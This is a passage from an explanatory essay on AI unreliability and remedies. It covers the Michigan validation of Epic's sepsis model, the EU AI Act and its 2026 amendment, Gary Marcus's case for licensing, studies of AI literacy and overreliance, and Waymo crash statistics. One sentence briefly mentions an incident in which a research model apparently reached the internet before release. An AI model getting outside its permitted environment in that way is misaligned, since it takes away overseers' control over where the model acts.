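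Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Their main measure, known as the AUC, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5. Epic's own documents reported between 0.76 and 0.83, and Wong's group found 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the results were:

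| | Stays |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Alert, and patient developed sepsis | 843 |
| Sepsis, but no alert | 1,709 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were right, so a doctor would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model could have helped most with patients whom doctors had been slow to treat, and it flagged 183 of them, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

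Epic objected that hospitals should tune the threshold to their own patients. In 2022 it released a new version for hospitals to train on local data, which answers part of the criticism. But Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found that a version of the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over whole hospital stays, and only 53% of the time when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. The model seems to have learned partly from what doctors did once they already suspected an infection.

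The program escaped review because in 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption assumed that a doctor's involvement made official testing unnecessary, which is the same faith in human oversight that Ben Green criticised. It is hard to see how a doctor could have reviewed a proprietary formula with dozens of inputs. In 2022 the FDA said in guidance that software that raises an alarm for sepsis is a device, and in April 2024 it authorised one from another company, Prenosis.

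This case supports AI Now over Tutt on the need for sector knowledge. Epic's model was not exotic, and an algorithm agency might well have classed it as low-risk. Seeing what was wrong with it required knowing when doctors order blood cultures. But a sector agency with that knowledge can't help if the law bars it from regulating such models.

### Europe's mixture

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines rules for sectors with rules for AI in general. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices. High-risk systems must meet requirements before they can be sold. Below them, some systems must disclose that they are AI or label what they generate, much as Etzioni proposed. The Act leaves everything else, such as spam filters, almost unregulated.

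An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. It can also count as high-risk if it is part of a product that already has its own safety law (Annex I), such as a medical device that uses AI as a safety component. The developer of a high-risk system has to manage risks, check the training data, keep logs, document the system, make it accurate and robust, and allow for human oversight. The Act lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, so part of Marcus and Davis's engineering advice is now in European law.

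Most of these requirements do not apply yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, and the amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the old and new dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
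| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, apart from those below |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes child abuse material or intimate images without consent; labelling duties for generators already on sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

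The delay came partly from the difficulty of turning general requirements into engineering. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked the standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then a new one in August 2025. The first standard, which appeared in October 2026, covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. The rest are still unfinished. The NIST framework and ISO 42001 also deal with process. Process standards probably came first because committees can agree on what a careful company does long before they can agree on how accurate and robust a hiring program has to be.

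The amendment also gave sector law a larger role. Machinery no longer has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Eurogip explains that manufacturers of AI-equipped machines will, in principle, not need a separate assessment under the Act. Mondaq describes the May agreement on medical devices as only a partial compromise. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Commission until August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements can be limited because a sector law already protects people equally well. It also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger someone. For example, a program that reduces an oven's energy use would not count as a safety component unless its failure could leave the gas on.

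The Future of Privacy Forum considers the amendment targeted, with the Act's core obligations untouched. The legal scholar Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), also finds that little of substance changed, but regards that as the amendment's failure. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. In December 2026, the requirements for the uses that worried the critics most, such as hiring and credit, are law, but companies have another year before they must meet them.

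### Marcus changes his mind about regulation

In 2019 Marcus and Davis told InfoQ that government should make sure companies building or using AI "follow ethical norms". They said only that one sentence about regulation, and did not mention a new agency or approval before release.

Marcus went much further on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, when he asked a US Senate subcommittee to require a safety review like the FDA's before a company released an AI system to the general public. Such a review amounts to a licence. He also wanted an agency that could monitor systems after release and recall them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified beside him and proposed licences for the most capable models. IBM's Christina Montgomery took the older position that government should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

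Senator Josh Hawley doubted that an agency would work. In a transcript reprinted in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), he said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He suggested letting people who were harmed sue the companies. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and that nobody knew how existing law applied to things like mass-produced misinformation. Tutt's argument about drugs supports Marcus, since people have trouble suing over a harm they can't trace.

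By the autumn of 2026 Marcus was making some version of this case almost weekly. He opposed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligent AI. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, might be necessary, but calls a permanent ban by one country too broad. He preferred Anthony Aguirre's proposal to let companies build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority that they can control them. Six days later, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) called on the public to stop using the technology because, he said, neither the laboratories nor the government had a serious plan. On 17 September he wrote that AI needs both liability and regulation, as aviation has. PBS News' *Self-regulation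 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reports his view that companies' self-regulation is inadequate, and Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that he considers White House safety frameworks insufficient too.

Marcus had moved from roughly Etzioni's position to Tutt's because his view of the institutions changed. He has called the technology unreliable throughout, and he still does not worry much about human extinction. In 2019 his main complaint about institutions was that researchers were studying the wrong things. By 2026 it was that companies were knowingly releasing dangerous products and that government was too close to them to intervene. The licence follows more clearly from this later complaint than from his technical criticism, because an agency would need a test that a general-purpose model could pass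 or fail, and Marcus himself criticised the Sanders-Casar bill as naive about how hard such systems are to measure.

### A model with no particular use

People who proposed regulating AI by sector in the 2010s assumed that each system had a specific purpose. IDx-DR, for example, analyzes images of the retina, and Epic's model predicts sepsis. But the same large language model can draft a letter, suggest a diagnosis and rank job applicants, and its developer may not know about any of these uses.

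The FDA's authority depends on what a maker intends its product to do. A company that sells a chatbot for diagnosis is selling a medical device, but one that sells a general-purpose chatbot generally is not, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Under the AI Act, a company that turns a general model into a hiring tool becomes legally responsible for a model it did not train. The 2026 amendment requires the original supplier to hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and provide technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of use may be enough to do this.

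Lawmakers have responded by regulating some models directly. The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. California's frontier AI law also applies to models regardless of how people use them. OpenAI now wants Congress to pass mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation, under which a company's duties would depend on what its model can do. AI100's panel had described a similar approach as misguided.

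The incident behind OpenAI's September pause shows a limit of regulating AI by sector. The model that reached the internet was still in research and had no customers or application, so no sector agency would have had reason to inspect it. Rules about use come too late for a model that can do harm before anyone puts it to use.

For ordinary unreliability, though, the older assumption holds up well. A model that is wrong once in a hundred answers may be fine for drafting letters but unacceptable for setting insulin doses, and a hospital can't learn which patients the model will fail by testing the model alone. Michigan's researchers learned how Epic's program performed by running it on Michigan's patients. General-purpose models have given regulators more to do, but the work AI Now wanted sector agencies to do is still needed.

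### What heavier rules would cost

In 2019, Marcus and Davis worried most that AI's benefits would never arrive, and strict approval requirements could cause that. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per thousand women than radiologists without it. If a regulator delayed such a programme for a year in a country that screens a million women annually, doctors would find about 1,400 cancers later than they could have, though some might never have caused harm. Nobody blames regulation for these late diagnoses, so an agency risks more by approving a bad device than by delaying a good one.

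Rules can also reduce competition. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, estimated that Europe's data protection law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store, and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have deserved to go, since the law was meant to stop careless use of personal data. But large companies have an advantage over start-ups because they can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over many customers. This is one reason to be suspicious when a market leader such as OpenAI asks for regulation, and it gives some support to Hawley's warning about capture. The Trump administration objects on strategic grounds. In September 2026, the president said that the United States must not lose its lead over China, according to PBS News.

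The medical evidence suggests that the amount of regulation matters less than what it requires. A 510(k) application takes a company time and money, yet it can succeed without a prospective study of patients. The Michigan study used records the hospital already had and found that the sepsis model missed two thirds of the cases. Requiring hospitals to run this kind of check before switching on an alert would be cheap and would not require a definition of AI.

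## Teaching the public how AI works and fails

A hospital will test an alert on its own patients only if someone there knows to ask. Marcus and Davis wrote *Rebooting AI* partly for such people. They told InfoQ that they wanted to reach decision-makers in government and industry, who needed guidance to get AI's benefits and avoid its hazards, as well as general readers, journalists and AI researchers. Broussard, Mitchell and Shane also wrote for a wide public, and each taught readers in a different way.

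### The Titanic, a robot dog and a paint chart

In *Artificial Unintelligence*, Broussard has her readers build a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The exercise, a common one for beginners, is to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The usual training file gives the sex, age, class and fare of 891 passengers and whether each survived. In it, 74% of the women and 19% of the men survived, so a program that predicts that every woman lived and every man died is right about 79% of the time. A decision tree, a simple kind of machine learning, finds this split by itself and then divides the groups further. For example, it can separate out the women in third class, only half of whom survived.

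A reader who has followed these steps knows that the machine "learned" by counting who lived. The reader can also see that the file doesn't record which officer a passenger met, though one officer let men into the lifeboats when no women were waiting and another turned men away. Broussard holds that all data are "socially constructed", because people decide what to record and how. Altschuler, in *Meredith Broussard’s ‘Artificial Unintelligence’*, calls this the book's most valuable lesson, but thinks Broussard would have been more persuasive if she had also examined some of the benefits of digital technology.

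Mitchell explains the methods in more depth in her 2019 book. She teaches reinforcement learning with a robot dog, Rosie, that learns to kick a ball. Rosie can step forward, step back or kick, and gets a reward only when she kicks the ball. At first she acts at random. After her first success she records that kicking is valuable when she is next to the ball, then that stepping forward is valuable when she is one step away, and so on backwards. She ends up with a table of numbers that gets her to the ball but doesn't describe what a ball is. Mitchell also describes a student in her group who trained a network to pick out photographs of animals. It did well, but he found that it was relying on blurred backgrounds, which are common in animal photographs because the photographer focuses on the animal.

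Shane taught by making people laugh. She trained small networks on lists of paint colours, recipes and chat-up lines, and published what came out. One network named a paint "Stanky Bean", and another wrote the chat-up line that became the title of her book. Her serious point was that a program will take any shortcut that satisfies its instructions. For example, she showed that an image-labelling program reported sheep in pictures of empty green hills, presumably because its training pictures of green hills usually had sheep in them.

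### Six questions for a headline

In 2019, Marcus's *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI* gave readers a checklist adapted from his book with Davis. His main example was Microsoft's announcement that its AI could answer questions about a document as well as a person could, which Newsweek reported under the headline "Robots Can Now Read Better than Humans, Putting Millions of Jobs at Risk". The test only required the program to highlight words in a passage. Marcus wrote that if a passage mentioned that Alexander pointed out a cat to Chloe and that she went to pet it, Microsoft's program could not have worked out whether Chloe saw the cat, because the passage never states it.

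The table applies the six questions to a result from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Question | Answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| What did the system actually do? | It worked out the rules of small games without instructions and completed nearly all of them |
| How general is the result? | Not very: the rules never change and chance plays no part |
| Can I try my own examples? | Largely: people can use the model and play some of the games, but OpenAI hides the model's reasoning |
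| Better than which people, and by how much? | It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels |
| How far does it take us towards genuine AI? | Disputed: Marcus welcomed the model's symbolic notes but expects trouble with open-ended tasks |
| How robust is it? | Its score fell by more than a third when it could keep only its notes |

The answers to Marcus's questions about the Microsoft program support very little of the Newsweek headline. For the ARC Prize test, the answers narrow the claim but leave most of it intact, so the list is useful for more than deflating hype. But it has no question about who ran the test. ARC Prize ran this one, whereas Microsoft had announced its own success, so a reader should weigh the two results differently.

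### What the remedy assumes

According to Meredith Broussard's website, people who understand the limits of what technology can do will make better choices about what it should do. Put in full, the argument has four steps:

1. People learn how AI systems work and where they fail.
2. Their trust becomes calibrated, meaning that they rely on a system when it is likely to be right and check it when it is not.
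3. They make better decisions, such as watching the road in a car that mostly drives itself.
4. As customers, employees and voters, they press companies and governments to stop using systems that don't work.

This remedy addresses overtrust directly. Through the fourth step, it could also weaken the hype and commercial pressure described in the institutional diagnosis, but it does not address the technical fault.

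Knowing how AI fails in general may not help people judge when to trust a particular output. Someone who knows that translation programs lack common sense still doesn't know which of the forty sentences in a contract the program got wrong. Being able to judge this may not improve people's decisions either, because many have no say in how a program is used. A hiring program can deny an interview to an applicant who understands training distributions perfectly. Patients in Michigan also did not choose to have Epic's model monitor them for sepsis.

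For these people the remedy depends on public pressure, which has sometimes worked. In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled school exams, the English exam regulator used a formula to adjust the grades teachers had proposed, and it lowered nearly 40% of them. Students protested, and the government abandoned the formula within days. The students didn't need a course in statistics to object, because they could see their own results and knew that the formula marked them partly on how earlier pupils at their school had done. Someone who wrongly gets a high risk score from a secret formula usually has nothing to compare it with. ProPublica's reporters showed in 2016 that one such formula, used in American courts, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. That took a few trained journalists with access to the records, so it is a better argument for Broussard's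 wish that journalists investigate algorithms than for educating everyone.

### Does knowing more make people more careful?

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. They found this in data from 27 countries and in six further studies, which had between 234 and 1,099 participants each. Most people expect the opposite, and all 36 executives the researchers surveyed at an insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

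In one of these studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and then rated how far they would let a chatbot do their written assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (hand in its text unchanged). Students who answered ten more questions correctly gave ratings about half a point lower. The effect was usually modest. In the four studies that used one overall measure of willingness to use AI, knowledge accounted for 0.5% to 10% of the differences in willingness between people.

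Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense of magic. People who know little about AI are more likely to feel awe when it writes a poem or judges a joke, and the awe makes them want to use it. Compared with better-informed people, they feared AI more and did not think it more capable. For tasks that seem to need no human qualities, such as calculation, the better-informed people were keener to use AI.

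This supports the first part of the critics' argument, since people who understand how AI works seem less dazzled by it. But wanting to use AI is different from believing its mistakes, and nobody in these studies was taught about AI. The findings also show why companies might not want to teach the public. Tully and colleagues advise firms that they may benefit from targeting people who know less about AI, and warn that demystifying it could reduce its appeal. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) includes a discussion question for marketers about where to draw the line between creating excitement and misleading consumers.

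Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied trust more directly in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. They had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test with help from ChatGPT. The participants averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample who had worked without AI, but their average estimate of their own score was 16.5. They also thought ChatGPT would have scored 17.7 on its own, when it averaged 13.7, so they may have overestimated themselves largely because they overestimated ChatGPT. A second study of 452 people, which offered payment for accurate self-assessment, gave similar results.

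People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was only 0.21, so self-rated understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation, and part of the link may be that confident people rate themselves highly on everything. People can also understand how AI works without having practised catching its wrong answers. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy "might be very technical" and may not help people to work well with AI.

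### Trials of teaching and warnings

A lesson can reduce overreliance by helping people tell good advice from bad (calibrated trust) or by making them accept less advice of every kind. Both effects will look like success in a trial that only counts how often people accept wrong answers.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a short general text about ChatGPT or a longer one that also explained how it works, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Puppart and Aru counted how often the students accepted wrong suggestions and how often they rejected correct ones.

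| | General text | Text with limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong suggestion | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected a right suggestion | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in the first row could easily be due to chance. The rise in the second was statistically significant and fairly large (a standardised difference of 0.78). The estimates are rough because there were only 36 students, and the students had read the longer text for only about four minutes.

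Earlier trials that Puppart and Aru review were more encouraging. In a 2021 trial, Chiang and Yin warned people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data, which is also the critics' technical diagnosis, and the warning reduced overreliance. According to the same review, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that a reminder to verify a language model's answers reduced both kinds of mistake. Chiang and Yin's warning may have worked better than a general account of ChatGPT's faults because it told people when to be suspicious.

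Practice may work better than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six had attended a two-hour workshop where they learned how chatbots fail and practised judging and improving the chatbots' answers. Two days later, all 116 did six science exercises with a chatbot. Each exercise came with a suggested question to type in, and half of these questions left out something important.

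Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the faulty questions, compared with 67% for other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They accepted good questions almost as often as the other pupils, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. Their final marks were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the two groups may have differed beforehand, and nobody knows whether the habits lasted longer than two days.

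Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' ratings of their own understanding of AI did not predict how they behaved or how well they did, which is a reason for caution about studies that measure success with a questionnaire. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training scored higher on overall AI literacy than a control group (55.2 compared with 51.4), but they did not rate themselves as better at recognising when AI was trying to persuade them.

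Knowing the subject also seems to help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions when both were shown an AI's suggested answers. When the suggestion was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. The tutors therefore still went wrong in most of these cases, much as the radiologists with automation bias had.

### From a Finnish course to European law

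Governments adopted this remedy early, mostly without reference to the critics. In spring 2018, when Broussard's book came out, the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched Elements of AI, a free online course that requires no programming. Students plan how a robot can ferry a fox, a chicken and a sack of feed across a river, update probabilities by hand and learn what a neural network computes. The first goal was to teach 1% of Finland's population, about 55,000 people. Finland later paid to translate the course into the EU's other official languages, and more than a million people worldwide have signed up. Like Mitchell's book, the course explains how the methods work. But enrollment does not show whether students rely on AI more wisely, and people who volunteer for such a course are probably not the ones most inclined to see AI as magic.

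In May 2025 the OECD and the European Commission published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools, which reach almost every child. It lists 22 competences under four headings: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. For example, pupils might have to judge whether to accept an AI's answer, or whether a task needs AI at all. The second question is close to Broussard's complaint about technochauvinism. In 2029 the OECD also plans to include media and AI literacy in PISA, its international test of fifteen-year-olds. If the questions test what pupils do with a faulty answer, the results will give governments much better evidence than enrolment figures do. For adults, the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* describes plans to raise awareness and encourage public dialogue.

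The EU also made AI literacy a legal duty in its AI Act. *Article 4 AI literacy* (European Union, 2024) required companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The duty began in February 2025, well before most of the Act. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, by interface, points out that the Act never defined "sufficient" and that the Commission's guidance did not prescribe a curriculum, test or certificate.

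The amendment of July 2026 weakened the duty. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of" AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones. Negotiators rejected a purely voluntary version proposed by the Council, which represents national governments, and settled on what lawyers call an obligation of means, under which a company has to make an effort but need not achieve a result. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German learning platform KI-Campus, welcomes the compromise and notes that employers do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

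A bank can therefore comply with Article 4 by giving its loan officers a suitable course, even if they get no better at spotting the model's errors. The duty covers the bank's staff and others who operate the system on its behalf, but not applicants who are refused loans. Those applicants have no choice about the system, and Article 4 helps them only if the loan officer has learned something and has the authority to act on it.

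A guide for public bodies from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) continues the critics' style of teaching. It warns that companies often use "AI" as a "shiny marketing term" and advises officials to see through the hype before they weigh a product's benefits and drawbacks. Officials who buy AI systems decide for thousands of people, so teaching a few of them could achieve more than teaching the same number of citizens.

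### When the machine is usually right

The critics' examples are dated. Someone who types Mitchell's sentence about the pig and the pen into a current chatbot will probably get a sensible translation, and may conclude that her warning is out of date too. Shane's examples have a different problem. Her networks made obvious mistakes, such as naming a paint color "Stanky Bean", but an invented date in a well-written paragraph looks just like a real one. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check, especially if they are new to a subject.

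Lessons about how AI systems are built and tested stay useful longer than examples of particular mistakes. People still decide what goes into the data, a network can still identify the object in a photograph correctly by relying on the background, and when a machine is said to outperform humans, it is still worth asking which humans it was compared with.

A newer problem is that people may trust good systems too little. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports an experiment in which participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its incorrect advice. Following the advice every time would have been the right choice in 75% of cases, but participants chose correctly whether to follow it in 64%. The experiment presented the advice in several ways, which changed how often participants followed it but not how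 well they told good advice from bad.

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) found that students using ChatGPT for quiz questions ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts, and followed an incorrect suggestion in about 4%.

General warnings about AI's limitations do more harm as models improve. In the Estonian trial, where half the suggestions were wrong, students who read the general text correctly accepted or rejected a suggestion 62% of the time, and those who read about the limitations did so 57% of the time. If 95% of the suggestions had been right, and the students had accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, the figures would have been 79% and 63%, tripling the gap. The students would surely have adjusted somewhat to a more reliable machine. The trial also exaggerated the harm of doubt, because students who rejected a suggestion could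 not choose that answer afterwards. In real life, they might have worked it out for themselves.

Researchers at MIT found that people who relied on AI to verify news became 15% worse at detecting fake stories without it, MIT News reported in June 2026. People learned better from an AI that asked questions than from one that simply gave them the answer.

Such changes to the machine may do more than teaching its users, because they take effect when someone has to decide whether to accept an answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that people are less likely to accept a wrong answer if it begins with something like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the wording. It also reports that showing sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones, while explanations made them trust both. But an expression of doubt helps only if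 it appears where the model is likely to be wrong, and products differ so much in how often their models guess that no school course could teach one level of trust for all of them.

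## Not deploying AI where it is unreliable

People who cannot tell which of a machine's answers to trust can decide not to use it. Broussard made this case most plainly. In getAbstract's *The Technologies Are Not As Robust As Anybody Imagines*, an interview about one of her later books, she recommended "using the right tool for the task", which she said is sometimes "absolutely a computer". Other critics proposed stricter forms of restraint, which need different arguments.

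### Four kinds of restraint

The mildest form of this remedy is to choose a simpler tool. In examples cited by a 2019 LSE review of her book, Broussard suggests that schools might gain more from extra textbooks than from software, and cities more from public transport than from driverless cars. She told the Los Angeles Times about One Laptop per Child, a project to give schoolchildren cheap computers. Many rural pupils had no electricity at home, so the designers added a hand crank. The laptops still ended up being used to show films. Teachers lacked lesson plans and technical support, so books could have been a better purchase even if the laptops had worked perfectly.

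Another remedy is to wait until a system passes a test before deploying it. O'Neil's audits would work this way. She criticized a formula that scored teachers by their pupils' test results. It gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although he had not changed how he taught. Anyone who compared the two scores would have seen that the formula was no basis for firing people. In 2019, the AI Now Institute called for a halt to face recognition in sensitive settings until researchers had studied the risks and governments had passed adequate rules.

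Regulators can also limit where a system operates, for example to certain streets. The LSE review similarly distinguishes parallel parking, which is well defined enough for a computer, from driving in general.

The strictest form of this remedy is never to use AI for a given purpose. AI Now wanted regulators to ban the use of emotion recognition, software that supposedly reads feelings from faces, in important decisions about people's lives.

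Unreliability is a good reason to delay or limit the use of AI, but a weak reason to ban it permanently, because developers may fix the fault. Broussard's belief that machines will never have common sense could justify a ban for jobs that require it. Any other case for a permanent ban has to rest on something besides errors. O'Neil raised such an objection to employers checking credit scores. An applicant rejected for a poor score falls behind on bills and ends up with a worse one, so the prediction can be accurate partly because employers acted on it. The World Economic Forum's *Will self-driving cars will be “unthinkable” in 50 years?* (2019) reports Broussard's argument that passengers, especially women, would feel unsafe sharing a small driverless vehicle with strangers. The article notes that she cited no studies, but her objection would apply even to a car that never crashed.

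### The forecasts about driverless cars

Car companies made very bad predictions about self-driving cars. Elon Musk said in 2013 that Tesla would be making them by 2016 (Rinehart, 2024). General Motors promised to mass-produce cars without steering wheels by 2019, and Ford by 2021. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of Google's self-driving project had hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a licence.

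In 2019 Marcus and Davis thought driverless cars were "perhaps a decade or so away". Mind Matters (2019) quotes an article in The Verge that describes Marcus as bracing for a painful correction in expectations, and reports a growing concern that reliable self-driving might take "years, if not decades". The correction came when Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. The Next Web's *Why the dream of truly driverless cars is slowly dying* (2021) reported that some computer scientists expected fully driverless cars to take at least another decade and others thought they might never arrive.

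Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. In September 2026 it gave about 51,000 rides a day in California alone, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

Marcus and Davis were too pessimistic about cars that need no human driver under specified conditions, but they have so far been right about cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person could. Engineers call these Level 4 and Level 5, on a scale of automation that starts at Level 1. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) confirms that no Level 5 car exists.

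### How a restricted operating area works

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of streets, speeds, weather conditions and times of day in which the company lets it drive. A car restricted to Phoenix, for example, doesn't have to handle snow. Before opening a new area, Waymo maps the streets, runs trials on closed courses and tests the cars on public roads in phases. If the software has low confidence about what to do, it can send a question to remote staff, who answer it but do not steer the car.

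Restricting self-driving cars to a limited area responds to the critics' view that networks fail outside their training distribution, because it keeps most of the cases a car meets close to those it has trained on. But it can't exclude every odd case. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe was on a route its operator had already completed 73 times.

California has put the restrictions into law. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the commission approved a large expansion of Waymo's territory in August 2026. The DMV had approved the same areas in 2025. Waymo said it would still open them gradually.

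Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through the same process. In August 2023 the commission allowed it to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling over, a manoeuvre meant as a fail-safe, which dragged her about 20 feet and made her injuries worse. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying among other things that the company had not at first shown officials the full video. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024.

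### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its cars with human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had been in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, regardless of fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. It counts its own crashes from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its estimate for human drivers is based on police records from the same counties, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

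Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes because, by an official estimate, drivers do not report 32% of them to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police for each one. This excluded minor crashes, such as those that only scratched a bumper, and left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars to compare with police records for human drivers.

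| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough to report to police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference overall | 82% lower | 68% lower |
| Difference in San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |

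The overall result is solid, since Waymo came out far ahead under two quite different methods. The figures for single cities are less reliable. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars, which drove mainly in the dense centre of San Francisco, with drivers across a region that includes Oakland, which may have made Waymo look worse than it was. Their Austin sample was so small that the 4% higher crash rate there is weak evidence of a real difference.

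The study also contradicts an earlier claim in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that self-driving cars had roughly twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than people did. Other drivers also ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

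Some of Waymo's advantage may come from where and how its cars drive. Nearly half of the 64 crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and nobody has the mileage data to correct for this. In 31 of the 64, the Waymo car was empty, so no one inside could be injured. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

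It is too early to say much about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but human drivers would average only about 1.1 in 50 million miles, and would have a one in three chance of having none. RAND calculated that even 275 million miles without a death would be barely enough to show that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers.

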